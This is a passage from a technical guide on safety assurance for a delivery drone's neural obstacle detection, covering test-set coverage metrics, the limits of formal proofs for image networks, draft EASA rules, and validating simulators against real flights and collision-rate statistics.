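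A reviewer could also find defeaters in the argument itself. The case relies on authentication and encryption for the sensors and their link to the processor to keep sensor data genuine. Neither would stop an attack like DoubleStar, because projected light can produce a wrong distance even when the cameras are authentic and their link is encrypted. The case also states as an assumption that the team has identified all the security requirements, but this should be a claim with its own evidence.

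### A high average score can hide a failure on rare wires

Most of the evidence for the network's subclaim comes from labelled test images. The simplest summary is the share of obstacles the network detects, but that share depends heavily on which obstacles are common in the images. The figures below are invented.

| Obstacle | Number in the test | Detected in time | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
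| Trees | 5,000 | 4,985 | 99.7% |
| Buildings | 3,000 | 2,994 | 99.8% |
| Poles and cranes | 1,800 | 1,782 | 99.0% |
| Thick power lines | 150 | 141 | 94.0% |
| Thin cables | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
| **All** | **10,000** | **9,922** | **99.2%** |

The network detects 99.2% of the obstacles in the test set but misses most of the thin cables, which make up only 0.5% of the set. Retraining could raise the overall detection rate while lowering the rate for thin cables. For example, if the new network detected 14 more trees and 10 fewer thin cables, the overall rate would rise slightly and the rate for thin cables would fall to 20%.

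The team should therefore set a separate pass mark for each condition that matters, including at least the type of obstacle, the background and the light. The 40% is also uncertain, because 20 detections out of 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 28% to 54%. If 45 of the 50 cables were photographed against the sky, the test would also provide very little evidence about cables in front of trees.

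A test set that matches real-world conditions would contain too few rare hazards to measure how reliably the network detects them. If one delivery in 10,000 involves a dangerous thin cable, a representative set of 10,000 deliveries would contain about one such delivery. The team needs to include far more thin cables than the drone will normally encounter, measure the detection rate for each condition, and then weight the rates by how common each condition is in representative data.

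Wrong labels can make the results look better than they are. Suppose 200 cables appear in the images but the labellers notice only 150. The network detects 140 of those and none of the other 50, since a cable that is hard for a person to see is probably hard for the network too. The measured detection rate is 93%, but the true rate is 70%. The team can avoid this by stringing up cables at measured positions, so that the labels don't depend on someone seeing the cables in the images.

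Training and test images also need to come from different sites. If neighbouring frames of one video are split between the two sets, the network may score well on the test by recognising a garden from the training images.

In a robustness check, engineers alter the test images slightly and measure how much the results change. They might darken the images, blur them, or add glare and raindrops. Detection distance is a more useful measure here than whether the network detects the cable. If a slight blur cuts that distance from 6 m to 4 m, the network still detects the cable, but too late to meet the 4.7 m requirement. These random changes represent dirt and weather. An attacker would search for the change that does the most damage, so the security claims need tests that search for it too.

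### Checking whether the test data cover the operating domain

A team can fill in every cell of its test plan and still have a badly unbalanced set of tests. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues showed this with simulated encounters between aircraft in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026). The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, used data from earlier experiments on two small collision-avoidance networks, one that advises the aircraft to turn and one that advises it to climb or descend.

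For each network input, the researchers chose a target distribution, meaning the proportions in which different values ought to appear. They divided the range of most inputs into 100 bins and compared the target with about two million rows of data for each network. One of the measures they used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the share of the data that should fall in a bin and q is the share that does. The result is zero if the two distributions match. The researchers suggested treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but EASA has set no such limits.

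The data differed most clearly from the target in the altitude difference between the two aircraft. Most encounters had altitude differences of less than 500 ft, while the target spread them more widely over a range of 2,800 ft above and below. The divergence was 1.04, about twice the failure limit, even though the data spanned 93% of the intended range and filled 90% of the bins. The time until closest approach matched its target almost perfectly, with a divergence of 0.0002.

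The result depends on the measure used. The same altitude data rated "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. Stefani and colleagues explain that empty bins greatly increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence but affect Cramér's V less. They also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions. It rejected even the time data, because with so many rows even tiny differences are statistically significant.

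The study gives good reason to distrust a report that "90% of conditions were tested" if it omits how many tests each condition received. It does not show that the networks are unsafe. The researchers had to assume the target distributions, and they acknowledge that real encounters may cluster at small altitude differences, as their data did. The original experiments were also not designed to cover the whole range.

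For example, suppose 20% of the cables at delivery sites are thin but only 1% of those in the test images are. The test images include both thin and thicker cables, so the coverage is 100%. The divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99), or about 0.43, which is poor on the researchers' scale.

Checking one property at a time still leaves gaps. A test set could have the right shares of thin cables and low sun, but no thin cable in low sun. Stefani and colleagues check pairs of properties in a separate step. A crash might depend on three at once, such as a thin cable in low sun in front of trees, so the team should also check the triples that its hazard analysis suggests. Coverage also means less for images than it does for these networks, because two pictures can share the same cable thickness, background and light and still differ in thousands of other ways that might affect the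 network.

### Why proofs for small networks don't carry over to camera images

For a small network, engineers can sometimes replace many tests with a mathematical proof. Zeroual assigns interval analysis to the false-input requirement. This method calculates the outputs a network can produce over a whole range of inputs at once.

For example, a unit might compute 2x − y and output zero if the result is negative. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, the output must be between 1 and 4. The software calculates bounds like these through every layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for "turn left" across all intruders within certain distances and angles is higher than the highest possible score for "turn right", the network never chooses right over left in that region, which no number of individual tests could establish.

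The calculated ranges are often too wide. If x lies between 1 and 2, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always zero. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the software divides the inputs into smaller regions and analyses each separately. The climb-or-descend network studied by Stefani and colleagues has five inputs in its original form, and halving the range of each gives 32 regions. An HD colour frame contains 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 = 6,220,800 values, and halving the range of each gives 2 to the power of 6,220,800 regions. Better software avoids splitting every input, but the size of the problem remains a serious obstacle.

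A more basic difficulty, which a faster computer would not remove, is writing down what to prove. "An intruder between 500 m and 1,000 m away" is a range of one input, but no set of pixel ranges describes "every image that contains a cable". Zeroual states that the method assumes each input has a clear, finite range. Pixels have one, usually from 0 to 255, but a proof over all possible pixel values would mostly concern random noise.

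Engineers can prove a narrower property of an image network, for example that it still detects the cable in one particular photograph if no pixel's brightness changes by more than a few levels. This is useful against faint noise. But if a dark cable with a brightness of 60 shifts by one pixel against a sky of 200, some pixels change by 140 levels. The proof does not cover the new picture, even though a person would barely see the difference.

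Proofs are still worth having for the parts of the drone that take only a few numbers as input, such as a steering network or a safety filter, but they depend on those numbers being right. If the camera network assigns a cable the same distance as the trees behind it, a steering network with a correct proof will still fly the drone into the cable.

### The European rules are still drafts

EASA has been working on what evidence to require for learned components. Its general proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had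 not yet responded to them.

A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned to publish it in 2026. Until it takes effect, drone developers have a good idea of what EASA is likely to require but no final rule to follow.

In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds guidance on reinforcement learning, which matters for learned steering policies, and on advanced automation, in which a system acts with little or no human intervention. A delivery drone that dodges a cable by itself fits advanced automation better than pilot assistance.

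The main technical standard, which will cover the development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning, is also unfinished. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International is writing it as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example uses and a document on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so developers of learned policies will have to wait longer. Certification is unsettled in the United States too, according to *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a government report.

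A team can prepare for the questions an authority is likely to ask. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking what a system should not be used for, how its developers selected and labelled the data, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. Another question is how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment. A team could answer many of these questions with an assurance case that has a clear operating domain and results for each condition.

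The paper also explains when a tool needs its own approval. Approval may be unnecessary if people independently check everything the tool produces. If the team relies on unchecked output for something that affects safety, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk. A program that labels cables automatically would therefore need such evidence unless people checked its labels.

### Do assurance cases encourage confirmation bias?

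Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases, which are assurance cases concerned with safety, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear results in its favour. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

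The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, supports her concern. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

A drone team could easily make the same mistake by citing hundreds of scans followed by safe flights as evidence that twice-daily rooftop scans protect a route from cranes. That evidence could all be accurate without testing the claim in the case that matters, when a crane goes up just after a scan, as one did in Tolleson.

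Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to rename them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Supporters can also reply that bias affects people whatever method they use. Someone who believes a drone is safe can fill in a checklist just as optimistically, and the checklist may not record their reasoning. A written argument at least sets out reasoning that a critic can challenge.

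Assurance 2.0 gives a more direct answer by requiring writers to look for defeaters, which is close to what Leveson wanted. But a team under pressure to fly can choose defeaters it already knows how to answer. The requirement works better if somebody who gains nothing from approval writes some of them, and if the team sets its pass marks before seeing the results. A reviewer should also ask which defeaters led to changes in the design, the tests or the operating domain. If none did, it is more likely that nobody looked hard enough than that the team was very good.

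These precautions are sensible, but Bloomfield and Rushby support them mainly by reasoning, not by showing that they reduce accidents, so Leveson's demand for evidence applies to the newer method too. The criticism is a good reason to distrust a case that contains only favourable evidence, but a weaker reason to do without a written case. Without one, the reviewer would still have to decide whether to let the drone fly, and would have less of the team's reasoning to examine.

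## Choosing a simulator and checking it against reality

Parts of the detection argument need evidence from simulation, because no team will fly a drone at hundreds of real cables to measure how often it hits them. The argument must then include defeaters about the simulator, such as "The simulated cables are easier to see than real ones". That defeater concerns the reality gap, the difference between how the drone behaves in simulation and in the world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) explains that the gap can lie in the sensor data, the surroundings, the timing or the aircraft's movement. A simulator that is accurate enough to support one claim may therefore be useless for another.

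### What a simulator has to reproduce

The claim that the drone can stop within 4.7 m depends mainly on how well the simulator models weight, thrust, drag and motor delay, and hardly at all on its images. Simulators often treat motors as responding instantly, according to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), but tests on very small drones found a time constant of about 0.15 s. A similar lag would add about 0.4 m to the stopping distance at 3 m/s. The simulator in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) models the motors, battery and aerodynamics, and delays each command by 40 ms.

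The priorities reverse for the claim that the network detects a 10 mm cable. The simulator has to accurately reproduce the cable's thickness, colour and background, and the camera's resolution, blur and noise. Software that samples one point per pixel draws a cable half a pixel wide as broken dashes or leaves it out, while a real camera averages the light over each pixel and records a faint line.

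Lidar has a similar problem. In *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a drone trained in simulation sometimes failed to avoid thin obstacles in real flight. The researchers suspect that some materials reflected too little laser light for the lidar to detect. Their simulator did not model such missed readings.

Weather affects both claims. *ROScopter* (2026) describes a drone that flew much the same path in a windless simulation and in a mild real wind. This suggests that light wind matters little on a simple route, but it provides little evidence about the 8 m/s limit in the earlier example.

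The claim about a 0.3 s response depends on the simulator's timing and on running the same autopilot code as the aircraft. The rule for counting a collision also matters. In a ground-navigation test in *GASE* (2026), the success rate was lower in simulation than in reality because the simulation counted collisions more strictly. Underestimating success is safer than overestimating it, but it can lead a team to spend time fixing a fault that the real drone doesn't have.

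### Replay, full simulation and hardware in the loop

Teams usually combine three ways of testing, because each leaves out something important.

| Method | What happens | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The network processes recordings from real flights | Missed and false detections in real images | Whether the drone would have avoided the obstacle |
| Full software simulation | A desktop computer generates the sensor data and runs the drone's software | Bad manoeuvres, forgotten obstacles, and situations too dangerous to fly | Whether real images would give the same detections, or the onboard computer would keep up |
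| Hardware in the loop | The drone's own computer processes simulated sensor data | Slow processing, overheating, and too little memory | Whether the simulated images are realistic, or the real cameras work |

TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project, tested a self-driving golf cart at two of these levels and found different problems at each (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*). In the full simulation, the computer could process only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so the lag kept growing. If a drone simulator fell behind at that rate, its lag would reach 0.3 s, the whole response time, within six seconds.

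The team then put the real cart on rollers in a test room, facing a panel with a picture of a car. The network often labelled the panel a bed, probably because of the white space around the car. A single false braking signal stopped the cart completely. The lidar, which was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, sometimes missed an obstacle there. The full simulation had not shown the low detection rate, the unnecessary stops or the blind-spot failures.

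However, the test room was so small that the engineers had to scale down the cart's distances and speeds, which affected its response timing and made its camera distances less reliable. The "bed" label may also reflect the panel more than how the network would treat a car on a road. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend stating and justifying the role of each kind of simulation, and gathering evidence about the simulator itself.

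Tests can also use mixed reality, such as flying a real drone in an empty hall while software supplies images of obstacles. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that mixed reality matched real driving better than full simulation did, and that camera images accounted for much of the difference.

A report of "real flights" may therefore involve simulated vision. In *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026), a real drone flew through a real gate, but a motion capture system measured their positions and software drew the gate's outline for the learned policy. The flights tested the policy's handling of real aerodynamics, but not whether a network could find the gate in camera images.

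### What one open simulator includes, and how fast it runs

The aerial-autonomy-stack of Panerati and colleagues shows how the parts fit together. It has three software packages: one for the simulated world and the autopilot, one for the drone's perception and decision software, and one for the ground station. Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, calculates the drone's motion in 4 ms steps for the PX4 autopilot and generates the camera and lidar data. An object detector processes the images, and the decision software sends commands to the autopilot, which drives the simulated motors.

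All the parts follow the simulator's clock, so they stay synchronized when the simulation runs faster than real time. For hardware-in-the-loop testing, the team moves the drone's package to a Jetson, the kind of small computer that many drones carry.

On a powerful laptop, one PX4 drone with a camera and lidar ran at 10.5 times real time, and six drones ran at 1.7 times. Two copies of the simulator, with one drone each, reached a combined 17.5 times real time. At the single-drone speed, 1,000 descents of 30 seconds each would take about 48 minutes.

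Part of this speed comes from simplified sensors. The default camera produces 320 by 240 pixel images eight times a second, across a 100-degree view. At 4.7 m, a 10 mm cable would cover about 0.3 pixel, compared with two pixels for the camera in the earlier examples, so the default settings can't test the cable claim. A user can raise the resolution, but the published speeds would no longer apply.

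The Jetson also runs the network with its weights rounded to 16 bits, which could change a borderline detection. A team should therefore repeat its perception tests on the Jetson, even if the source code is identical. Panerati and colleagues list outdoor validation as future work, so their results show how fast the simulator runs but not how closely it matches outdoor flight.

A cruder simulator can help a team choose tests for the full simulator. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) reports that a single test with PX4 and Gazebo can take several minutes. The paper used a simulator that only estimates the flight path, and is about ten times faster, to find obstacle layouts that looked dangerous. Such a simulator could miss layouts that are dangerous only because of what the camera sees.

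### Which simulators are still maintained

*Survey of Simulators for Aerial Robots* (Dimmig, Silano and colleagues, 2023) reviews 44 drone simulators. Whether a simulator is maintained matters for safety evidence because a team will need to rerun its tests after every update to the drone, perhaps for years. An abandoned simulator may stop working with newer autopilots and leave the team unable to repeat its old results.

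The survey's maintenance information is three years old, so the table adds signs of use in 2026. One comes from *AgiPIX* (Kuruppu Arachchige, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open indoor inspection drone built together with a simulated copy.

| Simulator | Main attraction | Main drawback | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo | Runs PX4 and ArduPilot; large community | Plain images | Current; the basis of aerial-autonomy-stack in 2026 |
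| Gazebo Classic | Many older projects use it | Plain images; slow | Already being replaced by Gazebo in 2023 |
| Isaac Sim with Pegasus | Realistic images; works with PX4 | Needs NVIDIA graphics hardware | Current; the basis of AgiPIX's simulator in 2026 |
| AirSim | Realistic images; simulated weather | Needs a lot of computing power | Microsoft moved its effort to a successor, Project AirSim |
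| Flightmare | Realistic images at low computing cost | Ageing software | Not actively maintained in 2023 |
| FlightGoggles | Combines real flight with simulated images | Ageing software | Not actively maintained in 2023 |

Gazebo would be a reasonable choice for testing the delivery drone's autopilot and manoeuvres, and Isaac Sim for tests that depend on images. Using two simulators takes more work, but a result that appears in only one is a useful warning. Before committing to either, the team should check its recent releases and whether it supports the drone's exact autopilot version.

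### When identical runs give different results

The same simulated test can give different results when it is repeated. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated over 5,000 flights with PX4's camera-based obstacle avoidance in Gazebo, repeating each test nine or ten times. In difficult cases, the drone passed some runs and failed others, or went around an obstacle on a different side. The researchers looked for obstacle layouts that produced inconsistent paths, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

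The differences come from tiny variations in timing and arithmetic. If one run processes an image a few milliseconds later than another, the drone turns slightly later, and its next image is different. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study of simulated driving in which the pass-or-fail verdict changed between repeated runs for up to 74% of tests in some set-ups.

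This makes it easy to believe wrongly that an update has fixed a fault. Suppose the old software crashes in 20% of runs of a certain test. If the update changes nothing, the next run has an 80% chance of passing. The team would need 14 passes in a row before the probability of getting them all by chance fell below 5%.

Strict control of the software makes simulation runs much more repeatable. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) reports that reruns with the same software versions agreed to within a trillionth. But builds for a desktop processor and a Raspberry Pi could produce different paths when the drone was close to losing stability. Jetsons use the same processor family as the Raspberry Pi, so the same thing could happen when a team moves its tests from a desktop to the drone's computer.

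Valle and colleagues found that cutting a failing test down to the events that cause the failure often makes the failure easier to reproduce. This helps with debugging, but the shortened test no longer represents a normal flight.

Perfect repeatability isn't always desirable, because timing varies on a real drone. A simulator that keeps every part exactly in step could miss a crash that happens only when an image arrives late. The team should use fixed timing to find and fix faults, then vary the timing over the range measured on the aircraft when it collects evidence. A repeatable simulator can still be inaccurate, and only a comparison with real flights will reveal that.

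### A credibility check

Before relying on simulated results, the team should check the simulator for the particular use it has in mind:

1. **State the use.** For example, "to estimate how often the drone fails to detect a 10 mm cable in time when descending at up to 3 m/s in daylight".
2. **List the simplifications** and how each could bias the result. A perfectly clean lens probably makes the simulated miss rate too low.
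3. **Set acceptance limits** before seeing any results, based on how much error the safety claim can tolerate.
4. **Fly matched runs** in simulation and reality, with the same software, route, speed, parcel, light and obstacles.
5. **Compare detections and estimated distances** as well as flight paths, using flights that nobody used to tune the simulator.

Suppose the team does this with 100 cables, stringing them up one at a time at measured positions. Each cable hangs 2 m to the side of the descent path, where the cameras can see it but the drone won't hit it. The team then recreates all 100 descents in the simulator. The figures are invented.

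| Measure | Limit set in advance | Simulation | Real flights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the planned path | Difference of 0.2 m | 0.06 m | 0.14 m | Pass |
| Cables not detected by 4.7 m | Difference of 3 in 100 | 2 of 100 | 14 of 100 | Fail |

The paths match because the drone didn't need to dodge, so it flew the same way whether or not it detected the cable. A team that compared only the paths would have accepted a simulator that shows a seventh of the real misses. The limit in the detection argument was one miss in 50, which the drone barely meets in simulation and far exceeds in reality.

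The team should also compare the results cable by cable, because a simulator that missed the wrong cables would poorly predict which gardens are dangerous, even if the totals had matched. If only one cable was missed in both the simulation and the real flights, the simulator reproduced one of the 14 real misses and added one that didn't happen.

To find the cause, the team can take the camera's recorded position for each real image, render the same view, and run the same network on both. If the network detects the cable only in the rendered image, a difference between the images caused the miss, because both tests use the same camera position and neither involves flight. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) similarly pairs real and synthetic driving images frame by frame.

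*A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) describes a more gradual approach, in which researchers replaced the simulated parts of a farm drone system with their real counterparts one at a time, over six levels. One level used a simulated flight controller but ran the real detection network on sections of an aerial photograph. If performance drops sharply between two levels, the part that changed is the first thing to check.

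Small differences between simulated and real images matter because any reality gap grows in a closed loop (*Physical AI*, 2026). If the drone detects the cable slightly late, it will be closer to the cable, capture the next image from a different angle, and have less time to react.

A simulator that fails the detection check may still be good enough for testing braking. The team could use it for that and take miss rates from real images. If the team improves the simulated images instead, it has to repeat the check with new cables, because tuning the simulator to match the first 100 cables would make a second comparison with them look too good.

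### How closely recent simulations matched real flights

Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues flew AgiPIX at up to 6 m/s and compared its path with that of its simulated copy. The real and simulated drones used the same software, matching sensor settings and consistent timing.

*Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting* (Miao, Yuceel and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated and real flights through round gates 78 cm wide. One version of the drone used a camera and a neural network to find the gates. Another got its position from motion capture and was given the gates' locations. The table gives each version's average distance from its planned path or from the centre of the gate.

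| Test | Simulated error | Real error |
|---|---|---|
| AgiPIX, figure of eight | 6.4 cm | 14.0 cm |
| AgiPIX, spiral | 3.7 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Gates on a left turn, motion capture | 5.8 cm | 11.6 cm |
| Gates on a left turn, camera | 9.5 cm | 17.7 cm |
| Gates in a random layout, motion capture | 5.7 cm | 5.9 cm |
| Gates in a random layout, camera | 9.5 cm | 17.1 cm |

The real errors were mostly about two to three times the simulated ones, but the differences of up to about 8 cm are small compared with the 3 m margin in the stopping formula. Simulators like these look good enough for testing paths at delivery speeds in calm air.

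In the random layout, the drone was almost exactly as accurate with motion capture as it was in simulation, so the simulated flight dynamics were probably good. With the camera, the error nearly doubled. Miao and colleagues attribute their failures mainly to the network mistaking a ladder for a gate and to a control loop that ran only eight times a second.

They report that their best camera version succeeded at 69 of 70 gates. For ten of the 70, the drone only moved sideways to follow a moving gate, so it flew through 59 of the other 60. A large gate is also much easier to see than a cable, and the AgiPIX path comparison didn't measure detection errors.

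Other results are harder to interpret. In *FlightDiffusion* (2025), a drone performed nine manoeuvres, including collision avoidance, 20 times each in Gazebo and in reality. The paper calls the overall success rates statistically equivalent, but it used a test for differences, and finding none is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small. Good results for easier manoeuvres could also mask a large gap between simulated and real performance in collision avoidance.

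A policy can also score well in simulation and then fail on a real drone. In *ClearNav* (2026), the new policy succeeded in 97.1% of simulated runs and a baseline policy in 90.3%. The new policy also worked on the real drone, but the baseline grazed the nets around the flying area or crashed into them. A third policy scored 61.8% on the same scenarios in another simulator. *ClearNav* warns against using that score to compare the policies, because the simulators differed too.

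### Why rendered images can mislead

A network can do worse on rendered images than on real ones because the rendering lacks details the network has learned to use. In an example from Dimmig and colleagues, a detection network found a toy can in Flightmare's realistic image but not in a comparable, plainer one from Gazebo Classic. A team that saw only the plainer image might have retrained the network unnecessarily.

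Rendering can also make the task too easy. A simulated cable may have crisp edges against a smooth sky, with no dirt on the lens or vibration to blur it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points to low-resolution models and generic materials as common weaknesses, because they lose fine textures and reflections.

A network trained in the simulator may also perform better there than in reality, because it may have learned features that exist only in the simulator. Miao and colleagues tested an earlier policy that flew a simulated course well. When they deleted all the gates, the drone kept flying the same route, which suggests that the policy relied on the background. Any team can easily repeat this test by removing the obstacles from its own simulation, and if the delivery drone still swerves without the cable there, it wasn't reacting to the cable.

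You can't tell whether simulated images are good enough just by looking at them. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) points out that image-quality scores measure how similar two images look, not whether a network interprets them the same way. An image that is missing a cable could still score very well, because the cable occupies so few pixels.

### The case for rebuilding real places from footage

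Neural rendering offers more realistic backgrounds by reconstructing a place from photographs or video. One popular method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and transparency until the rendered views match the footage, and can then render the scene from new viewpoints.

Miao and colleagues built their simulator from a three-minute video taken with the drone's own camera, and could then add, move or delete gates in a few thousandths of a second. A delivery team could film a real garden, with its hedges and walls, and test the drone against simulated cables in places where stringing up real ones would be dangerous.

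But the method is weakest in the conditions that matter most for the cable claim. If the original video barely shows a cable, the reconstruction may blur it into the background or leave it out. The reconstruction also keeps the lighting from the time of filming, and making the blobs brighter or darker doesn't recreate the glare of a low sun. Views far from the camera's original path are less reliable too, which matters when a drone swerves.

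An accurate reconstruction of one place also doesn't show how well a policy will fly in another. *GaussFly* (2026) reports that a policy trained in a reconstruction of one room succeeded in 80% of real flights in that room and 65% in a room it had never seen. Part of the drop may be due to a different obstacle layout, but a team that tested only in the first room would have overestimated the policy's success rate in the second.

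Another option is to adapt the network to the rendering. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) found that extra training on images with flaws like those in rendered images made a driving network behave more consistently across real and rendered images, without making it worse on real ones. The drone must then fly with the retrained network, because the simulation results don't apply to the old one. Retraining also doesn't restore a cable that is missing from the reconstruction.

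For the delivery drone, the most promising approach is to reconstruct the garden from footage and add a separate model of the cable, with its measured thickness and colour. The team would still have to string up some real cables in the same garden and compare how well the network detects the real and simulated ones. If the results match closely enough, the team can vary the simulated cables' positions far more widely than it could in real flights. If they don't, the reconstructed garden is still a better place to test manoeuvres than an empty field, but the team has to measure the miss rate on real images.

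## Measuring collision risk in simulation

Once a simulator has passed its credibility check, a team can use it to search for collisions, so that engineers can fix the causes, or to estimate how often collisions would happen in service. A search should concentrate on situations where collisions are likely, but an estimate needs tests that resemble ordinary operation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) splits the search into finding any failure and finding the most likely one, and says that approval depends on the estimate.

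### Why search results are not collision rates

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) tested PX4's camera-based obstacle avoidance by placing boxes along a simulated drone's route. A test counted as critical if the drone passed within 1.5 m of a box. About 10% of tests (265 of 2,716) were critical when a program placed the boxes at random within certain rules, compared with about 42% (375 of 900) when a neural network guided the placement. Both sets of tests used the same avoidance software, but the routes differed, which may explain part of the gap.

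Neither percentage measures how often a drone in service would pass that close to something. The 42% mostly measures how good the search was. Even the 10% came from a program that spread its tests evenly over different kinds of layout, without copying the layouts of any real place.

If a search finds no failures, the drone may be safe or the search may be poor. Even a long list of failures may all come from one fault. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), searches often converge on one failure, perhaps the most likely or the worst, and leave the others unexplored.

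### Drawing encounters at random

To estimate a collision rate, engineers draw encounters at random from a model of what the drone will meet, simulate each one and count the collisions. Katz and colleagues describe encounter models for aircraft based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. These models first draw a starting situation, including each aircraft's height and speed, and then draw how it changes from one moment to the next. The draws have to preserve the relationships between quantities. Higher aircraft tend to fly faster, for example, so drawing height and speed independently would produce many encounters that hardly ever happen.

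When air traffic controllers direct the aircraft, the model samples both flight paths together, because an instruction to one pilot often affects the other aircraft. When pilots fly by eye without such instructions, the model can sample each path separately and then combine them. Researchers have also built models for small drones, gliders and balloons. For a new type of aircraft with little data, they have to rely on expert judgement.

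The delivery drone needs a similar model for cables. Nobody has published one, so the team has to build it from a survey. The team might visit 300 gardens chosen at random from the delivery area and record each cable's thickness, height, background and distance from the delivery point. The simulator could then draw a garden, a time of day, a wind speed and a parcel weight for each run. The draws must again preserve correlations between conditions, such as low sun and long shadows.

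### What 3,000 runs without a collision show

Suppose every run in such a sample ends without a collision. The true collision rate could still be above zero, because a rare event may simply not have turned up yet. If each run has a probability *p* of ending in a collision, the probability that *n* independent runs all pass is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the results still allow at 95% confidence. For small values of *p*, the answer is very close to:

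p = 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 collision-free runs support a claim of at most one collision in 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 runs would all be collision-free less than 5% of the time. The same calculation gives the 149 encounters needed earlier to support a limit of one failure in 50.

A single collision weakens the claim, and a test that allows one needs about 4,740 runs to support the same limit. The team can't avoid the extra runs by fixing the fault after run 2,000 and doing only 1,000 more, because the first 2,000 runs tested different software. After the fix, it needs a fresh sample of encounters, because the new software may perform unusually well on those used to find and fix the fault.

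The bound also depends on what the team counts as an encounter. If one delivery in 100 involves a dangerous cable, 3,000 simulated deliveries contain only about 30 dangerous encounters. If the drone has no failures, the team can conclude that the failure rate is at most about one in 1,000 for deliveries overall, but only that it is at most about one in 10 for the dangerous encounters.

It is easy to simulate runs that aren't independent. Suppose the team simulates 30 gardens 100 times each, and whether the network detects a cable depends mainly on the hedge behind it. The 100 runs in one garden will nearly all pass or nearly all fail. The effective sample size for this kind of failure is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and even if no run fails, the problem could still occur in about one garden in 10. Varying the wind between runs does little to help, because the hedge behind the cable stays the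 same.

The sample must also represent the real operating domain. If the surveyed gardens were all in new suburbs with buried cables, adding more runs would not make the sample representative of a town with overhead cables.

To compare the result with a safety target, the team multiplies it by the encounter rate. In the earlier example for uninspected gardens, the drone met 0.04 dangerous cables an hour. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean one strike every 25,000 hours, four times the limit of one per 100,000 hours. To support a claim that the drone meets the limit, the team needs the roughly 12,000 clean runs calculated earlier, all of them on dangerous cables. At the speed of the aerial-autonomy-stack simulator, 12,000 descents of 30 seconds would take a laptop about nine and a half hours, and longer if the images were sharp enough to show a thin cable.

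Plain sampling is impractical for very rare events. Katz and colleagues give the example of a near mid-air collision with a probability of one in a billion, which would take billions of simulated encounters to measure. Three billion 30-second runs would take the same laptop about 270 years. Simulators that treat each aircraft as a moving point are much faster, but they don't test a camera.

Flight tests are too few to measure collision risk. During the development of ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the new collision avoidance system, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns. Even if these had been a random sample and all had gone perfectly, they would have supported an upper limit of only about one failure in 93 encounters. The engineers instead used the flights to correct and validate the simulation tools and to find problems with the alerts.

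### Correcting for conditions tested too often

As with test images, a team can simulate rare, dangerous conditions more often than the drone would meet them, as long as it gives each condition its real share when calculating the overall rate:

overall rate = sum of (share of operation × collision rate in that condition)

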